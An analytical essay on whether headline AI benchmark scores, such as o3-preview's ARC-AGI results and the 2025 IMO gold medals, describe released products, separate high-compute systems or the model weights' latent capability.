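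Google first described how the score depends on compute in February 2026, in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Parallel thinking let the researchers adjust how much inference compute the July system used. At each compute level, they ran the system exactly once on each of the 30 problems, without tools, and had people grade the results. Accuracy rose substantially as compute increased by orders of magnitude, then levelled off.

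A chart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) compares the July 2025 version of Deep Think with one from January 2026. The January version scores higher throughout and reaches about 90%. According to Feng and colleagues, it needs roughly a hundredth of the compute to reach the same score as the July version.

These figures are relative and don't give the amount of compute the olympiad run used. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) still described the compute use of Google's gold-medal system as unreleased. The paper estimates that a later gold-level system from the Chinese company DeepSeek could cost about $3,000 per problem at its maximum budget. That system used a different model and scaffold, so the figure gives a sense of scale but is weak evidence of what Google or OpenAI spent.

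### How hard the exam was

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the olympiad had revealed little about progress in AI because its problems were so uneven in difficulty. Epoch relied on ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale reaches 50 for problems that Chen calls "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | How the two systems did, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Got round the geometry with a lot of algebra |
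| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the straightforward human route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the straightforward human route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the straightforward human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, for only the second time since 2000, five of the six were rated 25 or less for difficulty. The other was one of only three problems since 2000 to be rated 50. A system that could solve medium problems but not hard ones would score 35 on this paper, the same as a system that could solve anything rated below 50.

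Earlier AI systems had solved harder problems than the first five. By May 2025, Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language, solved an IMO problem rated 40.

Problem 3 is an example of what Epoch AI means by a straightforward route. It concerns functions f on the positive integers that satisfy a certain divisibility condition. The condition holds for every pair of numbers, so a solver can learn a lot by substituting primes. One step of the proof has to show that an odd prime r with f(r) = 1 cannot divide any value f(n). If r did divide f(n), the condition would make r a divisor of rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. OpenAI's proof makes this argument in a few terse lines.

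Problem 1 fits Epoch AI's argument less well. In it, n lines must cover a triangle of points, which are all the points with positive whole-number coordinates (a, b) where a + b is at most n + 1. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any of the triangle's three sides, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. For n of 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle and the same number of sunny lines, so repeating the step reduces every larger case to n = 3. Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence, while both systems needed paragraphs of algebra.

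Chen gives problem 1 a difficulty rating of 5, the lowest on the exam, yet no publicly available model solved it when MathArena tested them. Human difficulty ratings are evidently a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a language model. Epoch AI guesses that the experimental models found their roundabout algebraic solution because they had more time to reason. If so, the extra compute most visibly earned points on this problem.

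### Problem 6 and "no answer"

The sixth problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The answer is far lower than the obvious guess of 4,048. According to Willison, 6 of the 630 contestants earned full marks on it and another 55 earned partial marks.

Hsu told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI "threw a lot of compute at problem six" and that the model eventually returned "No answer". The team was pleased, because earlier models tended to produce a convincing but wrong proof when they could not solve a problem. Wei said that the model "knew" it had no correct solution. Epoch AI found this plausible, since language models can judge fairly well whether a proof works.

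It is less clear which part of the system produced the "no answer". Each line of reasoning may have stopped on its own without a proof. Hsu recalls often seeing remarks like "no progress" in the model's working. Or some lines may have produced proofs that a selector then rejected. Google's later research agent, Aletheia, works in the second way. One component writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts reach a preset limit. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 advanced ProofBench problems and scored 96% on those. Whether it returns a solution depends partly on the scaffold, and the same may be true of OpenAI's system.

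One blank answer is weak evidence that a model can reliably recognise when it can't solve a problem. The IMO doesn't deduct points for a wrong proof, so a model that leaves a problem blank gives up only a small chance of partial credit. Brown also describes a research problem that a Stanford professor had repeatedly sent to try on successive models. Earlier models got it wrong, and the new one recognised that it could not solve it.

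Extra compute helps little when each attempt has a tiny chance of success. With a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, 10,000 independent attempts would produce a correct proof about 1% of the time, and a selector would still have to find it. The January 2026 version of Deep Think solved problem 6, using what Feng and colleagues call "extreme scale and simple prompting". But Google had trained a stronger model by then, and the problem had been public for six months, so Feng and colleagues do not claim that the model had never seen it. In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues report another solution, which people and models reached together. Neither result shows that the July models would have solved the problem with more compute.

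### Reliability, and proofs without a checker

Epoch AI grants that the golds showed reliability. Each system submitted one proof per problem and needed five completely correct proofs to reach 35 points. If each submission is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all five are correct is p⁵, which is 3% for p = 0.5, 33% for p = 0.8 and 59% for p = 0.9. Two companies both succeeding would be surprising at p = 0.8 (11%) but unremarkable at p = 0.9 (35%). These rates apply to submitted proofs, after any selection, so a single chain of reasoning may have failed much more often.

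In OpenAI's announcement thread, Brown instead credited new techniques that make language models much better at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing proofs. At the 2024 olympiad, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the systems then ran for two to three days. A program can check every step of a Lean proof, so a developer can generate as many attempts as the budget allows and submit one that passes, which almost completely solves the selection problem.

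The 2025 systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check infallibly, so a fallible grader had to judge them in training and probably again during the exam. Wei told Scientific American that some of the model's solutions ran to five or ten pages without a mistake, when many leading models could not write a coherent five-page report.

Google's gold-medal system still had difficulty judging proofs without a reference solution or marking guidelines. Luong and colleagues tested several models, including this one, on 1,000 proofs divided about equally among four grades from correct to incorrect. Google's system chose the right grade 50.2% of the time, against about 25% for guessing, and o3 did slightly better at 54.0%. Telling a correct proof from an incorrect one is easier than choosing among four grades, so these results understate how useful the model could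 be as a selector. Even so, a selector this fallible could hardly have turned mostly bad proofs into five perfect submissions in a row. Either the proofs were usually good to begin with, or the system judged them much more thoroughly than with a single query.

There is also some evidence that the gold-medal system was useful outside contests. Feng and colleagues describe an algebra calculation from an internal benchmark that three mathematicians had already solved. At first, no model could do it. The models made more partial progress as Google increased inference compute, and the gold-medal version finally found the answer, with a proof the mathematicians preferred to their own.

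Later results are mixed on whether other AI models were already at gold-medal level. On ProofBench's 18 new problems, the gold-medal system scored 61.1% and no model from another company scored above 17.5%. Google built the benchmark, and its system probably used far more compute than most of the others, but a gap that large is still strong evidence that the other models were not yet at that level. However, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that outside researchers used the public Gemini 2.5 Pro and an elaborate scaffold to solve the first five IMO problems, the same five that Google's system solved, though IMO coordinators marked only Google's proofs. When Google tested the researchers' pipeline on ProofBench's full set of 30 advanced problems, it scored 24.8%, against 65.7% for the gold-medal system.

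## Three readings of a headline score

A model's test score S(w, c) depends on its weights w and the configuration c in which it runs. If OpenAI used the same weights for both o3-preview runs, 76% and 88% are values of S for the same w in different configurations. Each olympiad system has only one published score from July 2025, and most of its configuration is undisclosed.

The three readings are different claims about S. On the released-model reading, a customer who buys the model can choose a c that brings S close to the headline score. On the separate-system reading, S varies so much with c that people learn very little from a score reported without its configuration. On the weights reading, the headline score is evidence of how high S can go for those weights, and it doesn't matter which c produced it.

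All three readings could be true of the same result. Suppose a company sold the exact weights it had tested, with a switch for the full-compute run. A customer could reproduce the headline score, the score would drop with the switch off, and the result would show what the weights can do. The readings conflict when some of these conditions don't hold and someone still wants a short answer to "how good is this model?"

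### The same car at a higher speed

On the released-model reading, the headline score belongs to the same model that users run, with inference compute at the top of its range. Users can turn that compute up or down, much as a driver changes a car's speed. A carmaker's quoted top speed likewise describes the car its customers own, even though few of them ever reach it.

OpenAI organises its catalogue this way. As of late 2026, its developer guide recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work. Developers name the model in one field of the request and the effort level in another. The levels are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", though each model accepts only some of them. A third field sets the mode to "standard" or "pro", and pro mode does more work on the same question. Effort and mode are independent, so a model that accepted six effort levels in both modes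 would have twelve configurations under one name.

The pro versions are the best evidence for this reading because they are the products closest to the headline runs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe o3-pro, which went on sale on 10 June 2025, as a version of o3 "designed to think longer". They also state that it "uses the same underlying model as o3", and give this as the reason for referring readers to o3's existing safety report. OpenAI does not define "underlying model", but the natural meaning is that both use the same weights. Its developer page, *o3-pro*, similarly describes the product as o3 "with more compute for better responses".

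OpenAI was more explicit about later models. In its GPT-5 safety report, it uses the label gpt-5-thinking-pro for gpt-5-thinking run with "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". It describes GPT-5.5 Pro in almost the same words. The run that won the olympiad gold also used parallel computing, so by the company's own usage at least that part of the run was a setting.

OpenAI's pricing for extra compute has moved in the same direction. o3-pro had its own name and price. From GPT-5.6 on, pro is a mode of the ordinary model. OpenAI charges the ordinary rate per token for it, so a pro answer costs more only because it uses more tokens.

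By OpenAI's account, the extra compute mainly made the model more reliable. Besides ordinary accuracy, the company compared o3-pro with its other models on a "4/4 reliability" test, which counts a question as solved only if all four attempts are right. If each attempt is independently right with chance p, the model passes with chance p⁴, so raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the pass rate from 41% to 66%. This fits the car comparison well, because the higher setting makes the model do reliably what it could already do most of the time.

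In July 2025 there was no product for the olympiad score to describe, so the released-model reading is a forecast about later products. OpenAI's team gave good grounds for such a forecast. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Noam Brown contrasted the project with earlier systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, which took years to build and could each do only one thing. He said the methods for longer thinking, hard-to-check tasks and parallel compute were all general-purpose, and that OpenAI had used them in other systems or planned to.

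Sheryl Hsu said in the same interview that nothing in the system was "very bespoke to IMO" and that she hoped the methods would improve ChatGPT and the company's agents. Alexander Wei reported that the model did even better on problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, than on olympiad problems. This is some evidence that the team had not built the system only for the IMO, although the Putnam is also contest mathematics. Brown said the next step was to build the result into OpenAI's models more broadly, which would take time.

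Changes to the settings complicate this reading. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because users preferred faster answers, and it shortened Extended by mistake. It trimmed Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended a day later, all without changing the product's name. A score measured on Extended in ChatGPT on 9 January reflected a thinking time that subscribers could not get for the next three and a half weeks. OpenAI also warns that thinking times are not directly comparable between models, because it tunes each model separately.

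A model run at a lower setting is still the same model, just as a car with a speed limiter is still the same car. But "the highest setting" has to refer to a setting that exists on a recorded date.

On this reading, the product at its highest setting should score close to the headline result. Because the semi-private set has only 100 tasks, a score of 80% or more for the o3 product would be consistent with o3-preview's 88%. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* lists 59% on ARC-AGI-1 for the version of o3 sold with the most compute.

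That is a clear miss, well below even o3-preview's low-compute score of 76%. But o3-pro runs on the released o3, not the model that ARC Prize tested in December 2024, so the result does not refute the idea that a configuration is a setting. The comparison with a car assumes that the released model is the same as the one tested.

### Six students and a team leader

In the first of three linked posts in July 2025, Tao wrote that AI capability spreads over several orders of magnitude, depending on what resources and help the tool gets and on how people report the results. He thought it was wrong, though tempting, to treat capability as "a singular quantity" that puts a task either within or out of reach of current tools. The two o3-preview runs differed in compute by more than two orders of magnitude.

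Tao explained the point with the olympiad's human teams. Each country sends six students and a team leader, who is often a professional mathematician. The students sit the papers alone. They may not talk to each other or to the leader, who argues for their marks afterwards but has no part in the exam itself. Tao then imagined seven changes to this format. Most of them have a close counterpart in the way a company can run a model:

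| What the team leader does | Counterpart in an AI run | The 2025 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gives students days per problem, or months inside a time machine while 4.5 hours pass outside | Long reasoning on a lot of hardware | Both companies kept to the time limit; neither disclosed the compute |
| Rewrites the problems in an easier format | Translation into a formal language | OpenAI used the official statements; Google's 2024 systems had needed translation |
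| Allows calculators, textbooks, proof assistants and the internet | Tools and search | OpenAI used none; Google supplied a corpus of solutions |
| Has all six work on one problem and share their dead ends | Agents that exchange partial results | OpenAI reported a "multi-agent" component; Google's system combined solutions |
| Suggests good approaches and steps in when a student is stuck | Hints, or a person steering | Google gave general hints; OpenAI announced none |
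| Collects all the solutions and submits only the best | Best-of-n with a selector | Neither disclosed its selector |
| Withdraws without telling anyone if no solution is good enough | Runs that nobody reports | Google had arranged its marking beforehand; OpenAI had not |

The time machine is an imperfect match, because it gives each student more time to think, while extra hardware mostly lets a company run more copies of the model. The sixth change is a closer match. Scientific American likened best-of-n to students who work separately, then meet to choose the strongest solution and submit only that one. It noted that human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed this.

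Students still write the solutions in all these formats. Yet Tao argued that a team that could not consistently win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of the altered ones.

Suppose a student solves each of the five easier problems half the time, with every attempt independent of the others. That student averages two and a half solutions and has a 3% chance of solving all five. If six such students try every problem, the chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98.4%. If their leader always recognises a correct proof, the team has a 92% chance of submitting five correct proofs, even though no student has become better at mathematics.

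The leader matters as much as the number of students. If the leader picks a correct proof only 80% of the time when there is one, the chance of five correct submissions falls from 92% to 30%. The 92% therefore describes six students, a leader and a rule about what they may submit, and it would be odd to quote it as one student's ability. On the separate-system reading, it is just as odd to quote 88% or 35 points as a model's ability.

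Defenders of the olympiad results can fairly reply that a company can run a thousand copies of a model in ordinary use as well as in a contest, so doing this is no more a trick than a person using their whole brain. The separate-system reading doesn't imply that anyone cheated. On that reading, the large system is real and can do what the headline reports, but readers mistakenly credit the result to something smaller and cheaper.

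Tao concluded only that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between the models and the contestants, unless the results came from a controlled method that the competing teams had not chosen themselves. He declined to comment on any self-reported contest result whose method had not been made public beforehand, and added that his remarks were not about any one company.

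ARC Prize puts a version of this reading into practice. Its results tables have a separate row for each effort level of a model, with its own score and its own cost. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini in April 2025, the rows looked like this:

| Configuration | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 41% | $1.22 |
| o3, medium effort | 53% | $2.52 |
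| o4-mini, low effort | 21% | $0.05 |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 42% | $0.23 |

(The costs come from the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so they are useful for comparing the rows but are not what the ARC-AGI-1 scores cost.)

o3 scores higher than o4-mini at the same effort setting, but not always when the settings differ. Moving o4-mini from low to medium effort doubled its score and brought it level with o3 at low effort, for less than a fifth of o3's cost. A buyer choosing between those two options learns more from the effort setting and the price than from the model's name.

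On this reading, the score should disappear when the configuration changes. An olympiad system that loses its parallel chains, its selector or its hints should no longer earn gold. A different model with a good scaffold should also achieve much of the same result.

The o3-preview runs only partly support this prediction. Removing more than 99% of the samples lowered the score by only 12 points, so a good deal of the score comes from the weights. A steep drop from 6 samples to 1 would support the separate-system reading much better, but there is no single-sample score to check.

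### What the weights could do if someone drew it out

On the weights reading, the headline run revealed a capability that the weights already had and that runs with less compute leave hidden. This reading starts from the premise that extra compute can't produce a high score without some existing capability. Six copies of an average teenager, for example, would still score close to zero at the olympiad, however well the team leader chose among their proofs.

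ARC Prize read o3-preview's high-compute run this way, calling it "a clear demonstration of what the model could do with unrestricted test-time resources". Epoch AI made a fuller argument about mathematics. No model did well at first on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held in March. Epoch AI's writer judged at the time that available models, including o3-mini, already had much of what they needed to solve many of the problems, and that small improvements could be enough. Google's Deep Think had solved one of those problems, the one with a difficulty rating of 30, by May. The writer therefore saw Deep Think's results on both olympiads as "simply realizing this latent potential".

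This argument needs some care because o3-mini and Deep Think do not share weights. If one company's model had the raw material and another company's later model solved the problem, the latent ability belonged to that generation of models. That is a reasonable claim about progress in AI, but looser than a claim about what one set of weights can do.

Epoch AI's other example does keep the model's weights fixed. MathArena's entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 IMO solved the problem with a rating of 25 and earned substantial partial credit on two others when Epoch AI counted the best of four submissions. Each submission was the winner of a 32-proof tournament, so the result drew on up to 128 proofs per problem. MathArena's team reported, anecdotally, that the tournaments helped a lot. Epoch AI concluded that extra inference compute alone gets a model much of the way to a gold-medal score.

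On the weights reading, a capability is like what philosophers call a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility and solubility as standard examples. A fragile thing is disposed to break when struck, and a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, a capability belongs to the weights whether or not anyone pays for the run that shows it.

The most careful version of this idea for AI comes from Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. A language model has no obvious way of trying, so they replace trying with a condition on its output. For a model M and a task T, the definition comes to this:

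A model M can do a task T if and only if there are background conditions under which, reliably across examples of T, M succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at doing T.

Much depends on what counts as M and what counts as B. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that scores possible next tokens. This function consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculation that the weights fill in. Everything else is a background condition, including how a program splits text into tokens, how it samples from the scores, the prompt, and any content filters. They admit that this division is largely a convention, but defend it as the one that best fits how researchers test models.

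The weights reading depends on the words "there is some set". A model that fails under one set of conditions may still have the ability, because it might succeed under another. Harding and Sharadin borrow the linguists' distinction between competence, which a speaker has all the time, and performance, which varies with the circumstances. Their example is Kevin, an expert at telling Ming vases from forgeries, who may fail in a badly lit room but still has the skill.

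One of Harding and Sharadin's examples for language models uses ARC tasks, the same kind of puzzle as in the o3 result. They cite Mirchandani and colleagues (2023), who found that splitting these tasks into tokens differently significantly improved models' performance. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a change like that affects how the ability is drawn out, but not the ability itself.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a minuscule chance of writing a perfect proof of any theorem, but nobody would learn anything from studying its abilities. A high pass@k for some huge k therefore does not establish a capability without more argument, because it requires only one right answer among k attempts at each problem.

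The condition about aim excludes a different kind of accident. A model told to output 57 whatever the question is will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when it changes in ways that don't. If the model is adding, 24 + 34 should produce a new answer, and "the sum of 23 and 34" should produce the old one.

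The same test would work on an ARC task. If a model has worked out the rule, its answer should change when the coloured cell in the test grid is given a different colour, but not when the three example pairs are reordered. A model that had only memorised the published answer would probably fail the first part. Harding and Sharadin concede that a purely behavioural test cannot settle every case and that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

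To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would run many examples under several sets of conditions and discard outputs that were not attempts at the task. They would credit the model with the ability if it then succeeded reliably under any one set. To compare two models, they would test each under the conditions that suit it best, even if those differ. This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint about o3's 88%, that earlier ARC entrants had far smaller budgets. Their remedy would be to find out what the earlier systems could do at their own best settings. Holding o3 to an old budget would measure its performance under that limit rather than its competence.

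Applied to o3-preview, the analysis gives a neat result. The number of samples is part of B. The low-compute run shows performance under tight conditions, the high-compute run shows performance under generous ones, and the better run is the better guide to what the weights can do. (This assumes that whatever chose among the 1,024 grids is a background condition and did none of the solving itself, which is open to dispute.)

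Harding and Sharadin can also explain how a headline score can be true even though customers might never see that performance. They distinguish a generic ability from a deployment-specific one. If a content filter blocks every harmful text a model produces, the model still has the generic ability to write such texts but lacks the deployment-specific one. A compute limit works in a similar way. A model's weights can have the generic ability to solve 88% of a set of puzzles even if no customer can buy a configuration that does so. Harding and Sharadin's example of a deployment is a web application in which the user controls only the prompt. OpenAI's newer controls for effort and mode give developers more of B to choose from, which should narrow the gap between the two kinds of ability.

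Their account has a limit that favours the separate-system reading. They suggest that if testers hold some part of the scaffolding fixed in every evaluation, that part can reasonably count as part of the model. When a scaffold chains many model calls in complicated ways, they think it appropriate to describe this as a real change to the architecture, "creating a new model". This rule gives different answers for the headline results. ARC Prize reported o3-preview at two sample counts, so the count is a background condition. Google later varied the inference compute of its olympiad system, so that compute is a background condition too. OpenAI has published one olympiad run of a "multi-agent" system, with everything fixed, so by this rule the 35 points may well belong to the whole system.

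Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a different model according to Harding and Sharadin, although they allow that fine-tuning that requires very few resources can be indirect evidence about the original. By that rule, Google's gold shows what the retrained model can do. How much it shows about the ordinary Deep Think depends on the amount of extra training, which Google has not disclosed.

In its weak form, the weights reading means only that some configuration exists in which the weights score 88%, and one run at that score proves it. A stronger form requires that the same weights reach about the same score under many different scaffolds, such as a vote, a learned scoring model, a few very long chains, or a loop of criticism and repair. If the score appeared only under one elaborate scaffold, there would be strong reason to credit the scaffold.

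No outsider can run that experiment on o3-preview or on either olympiad system. The nearest substitute is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell well short of gold on the 2025 problems in MathArena's tournaments but solved five of the six with the outside researchers' loop of checking and refinement. That result is enough to support the weak form. The stronger form would need several quite different scaffolds to match the loop's result.

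### Where the readings part

Four factual questions separate the readings. One is whether the company ever sold the weights it tested. The released-model reading is correct only if it did, or at least if the product inherited most of the tested model's ability. The weights reading can be correct without a sale, since an unreleased model also has capabilities, but then customers can't use the headline score to judge the model they have.

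If changing the configuration adds only a few points while the weights stay the same, a model's name is a fair summary of its score and the separate-system reading is pedantic. But if careful prompting, long reasoning and repeated sampling can turn a failing score into a gold medal, readers learn little from the name alone. The other two readings both assume large gains of this kind but differ on where the credit belongs.

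That disagreement is about whether picking the right answer counts as the model's own ability. A system that submits the right answer out of 1,024 has both written it and picked it out. The picking may be done by the model itself, a vote, a separate checker or a person, and whether it counts may depend on which.

Finally, the right reading depends on how long such results stay expensive. If an ordinary subscription buys the same score within a year, when it once took thousands of dollars per task, then the headline described the product, but too early. If the cost stays high, or falls only because companies train new weights, the expensive run remains separate from the product, with its own price.

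## Was the released model the one that was tested?

The released o3 was not the model tested on ARC-AGI, as OpenAI confirmed. Google's public version of Deep Think was a "variation" of its olympiad system, which may or may not have had the same weights. OpenAI had no product to compare with its olympiad model. The released versions of o3 and Deep Think scored well below the headline results. It is hard to establish why, because OpenAI changed o3's weights and configuration at the same time, and Google may have done the same with Deep Think.

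### Released o3 on the same puzzles

ARC Prize tested released o3 and the smaller o4-mini within a week of their launch in April 2025. It ran each at three effort levels on 740 tasks, some from ARC-AGI-1 and some from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor that it had introduced the month before. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. The ARC-AGI-1 results allow a comparison with December:

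| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 88% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 76% |
| Released o3, high effort | No score: 37 of 100 tasks returned, 82% of them right |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% |

ARC Prize scored the medium run slightly harshly, marking seven tasks as wrong because the model returned nothing for them. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, 16 points below o3-preview's cheaper run.

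At high effort the model timed out or failed to respond on 63 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of the 37 returned tasks right, or about 30. Its score on all 100 would have been about 30% if it had failed the other 63, and about 93% if it had solved them. That range is too wide to be useful, because it runs from below released o3's own low-effort score to above the best o3-preview result. ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard and asked people not to report the 82% as a score.

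The 82% is almost certainly too high as an estimate for the whole set. Early answers were right more often than late ones, and models with less compute had also done worse on the tasks that never came back. Timeouts would explain this if harder puzzles lead to longer chains of reasoning, which are more likely to time out. The o4-mini results also suggest that the estimate is too high. At high effort, o4-mini returned only 29 tasks and got 89% of them right, which would make it better than o3 if both models' returned tasks were equally hard. At medium effort, where both models answered nearly everything, o4-mini scored 11 points lower than o3.

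The medium-effort run helps narrow the range. Suppose medium effort also solved about 30 of the 37 tasks that returned results at high effort. Its other 23 correct answers then came from the remaining 63 tasks, a success rate of 37%. To match o3-preview's 76%, high effort would have needed to solve 46 of those 63, or 73%. To match 88%, it would have needed 58. High effort could possibly have doubled medium's success rate on these harder tasks, but moving from low to medium had raised the whole score by only 12 points. And o3-pro, which gives the released o3 still more compute, later scored 59%. The missing high-effort score was probably much closer to 53% than to 76%.

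OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, did not match o3-preview's 76% either. Released in August 2025, eight months after that result, it scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.51 per task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. GPT-5 was far more efficient, though, since $0.51 is about a fiftieth of what o3-preview's cheaper run would cost per task at o3-pro's price.

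### Five differences

ARC Prize listed five ways in which released o3 differed from o3-preview. Only one of them, compute, is a matter of configuration.

| Difference | o3-preview | Released o3 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased | A different model | Weights |
| Images | Text only | Text and images | Weights |
| Compute | 6 or 1,024 samples per task | Less, amount undisclosed | Configuration |
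| ARC training | Trained on ARC-AGI-1 tasks | No direct training on them | Weights |
| Product tuning | None reported | Tuned for chat and products | Weights |

"A different model" is the vaguest entry. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports more specifically that OpenAI told ARC Prize the released model had a different architecture and was smaller overall. ARC Prize's report mentions neither difference. ARC Prize did write in a social media post that all of the released "compute tiers" were smaller than the version it had tested, but this refers to compute and could easily be misread as referring to the model's size. A smaller model would explain the lower scores, but there is little evidence that the released model was smaller.

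The ability to read images can't have directly helped or hurt o3 on ARC-AGI, because ARC Prize gives models the grids as text. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, found that released o3 does much worse with images. They tested it on 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC format, at medium effort and without tools. It solved 77.1% when it received the grids as numbers, with ARC Prize's prompt from the o3-preview test, and 5.6% when it received them as pictures. Learning to handle images might have somewhat weakened the model's skill with text, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured that.

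The clearest difference is in compute, because OpenAI told ARC Prize that customers could not get as much as o3-preview had used. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* gives a typical answer time of under a minute, while o3-preview took 1.3 minutes per ARC task with 6 samples and nearly 14 minutes with 1,024. The released model therefore probably uses less compute than o3-preview did with 6 samples, and there is no o3-preview score at that level to compare it with.

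OpenAI said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, although the model had probably seen some of the public ones, which are widely available online. Losing the direct training may have lowered its ARC score by a lot or very little.

OpenAI's staff emphasised product tuning as the explanation. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said at the launch that the company had optimised the production model for real-world use and speed, and that benchmark "disparities" might follow. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Zhou as still believing it was "a much better model", partly because users would not have to wait as long for an answer. That may well be true, but Zhou's explanation also means that the December scores did not describe the released product.

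### Why nobody can divide up the drop

Between o3-preview's cheaper run and released o3 at medium effort, the score fell 23 points. It would be useful to know how much of that came from the weights and how much from the configuration. That takes four scores, and only two exist:

| | o3-preview's weights | Released o3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Six samples per task, as in December | 76% | Not published |
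| Medium effort, as sold | Not published | 53% |

The two known scores differ in both weights and configuration, so they don't show how much each change matters. If released o3 were to score 65% with six samples and the December selector, then changing the weights first would lower the score by 11 points (76 to 65), and changing the configuration next would lower it by another 12 (65 to 53).

If o3-preview scored a hypothetical 70% at medium effort, changing the configuration first would lower the score by only 6 points (76 to 70), and then changing the weights would lower it by 17 (70 to 53). Both invented scores could be true together, because extra samples help some models more than others. So even with all four scores, the share due to compute might not be a single number.

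It would be even harder to work out how much of the difference due to the weights came from images, ARC training or product tuning. That would require extra models that each differ in one respect, which only OpenAI could train. In October 2025, Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, noted the discrepancy between the two versions of o3 and wrote that the reasons for it "are not known".

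This complicates using o3 to support the separate-system reading. The product's lower score shows that the headline score didn't describe the product, but not that the high-compute configuration explains the difference, because a model with different weights might have scored lower at any level of compute.

### The same gap on FrontierMath

o3's December announcement included a second headline number that the product failed to match. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems, with answers that a program can check. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", when every model then available scored under 2%. When Epoch AI tested released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. By then OpenAI's o4-mini and the high-effort version of o3-mini, both smaller and cheaper,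 were outperforming it on this test.

BusinessGhana quotes Epoch AI on three possible reasons for the difference between OpenAI's result and Epoch AI's: OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold, used more compute, or tested on different problems. OpenAI's result came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290.

The change of problems alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 of the earlier problems, and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, released o3 would have scored 16% on OpenAI's set. Even this most favourable case leaves a gap of nine points.

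Compute and scaffold are more promising explanations, because OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to what Epoch AI later found. OpenAI did not explain exactly how its two figures differed, but if both came from the same model, the configuration alone could produce a gap of this size on FrontierMath. Results for o3-mini, which people could already use, provide some support. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* takes o3-mini's announced score to be around 30%, while Epoch AI's own run of the high-effort version gave 11%.

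On FrontierMath, released o3 roughly matched the lower of the two December scores, so its weights need not have been any worse at mathematics. On ARC-AGI-1, it fell well short of both December scores. One possible explanation for the difference between the benchmarks is that the December model had been trained on ARC tasks and released o3 had not. Another is that even the "low" ARC run drew six samples per task, while the lower FrontierMath score may have come from a single attempt.

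Both FrontierMath scores are also less reliable than they seemed in 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The errors were present in both tests of o3, so they are a poor explanation for the gap, but neither score should be compared with recent ones. The same page gives the instructions and token limits Epoch AI uses, but OpenAI gave no comparable description of the run behind its 25%.

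### Gold in July, bronze in August

Google came closer than OpenAI to selling its olympiad system. On 1 August 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, announced that the Deep Think model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was now available to subscribers of Google's top plan, which cost $250 a month. A "quick correction" followed. Subscribers had a variation of the gold model that was faster and better suited to daily use, and Google was giving the full model to a set of mathematicians. Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

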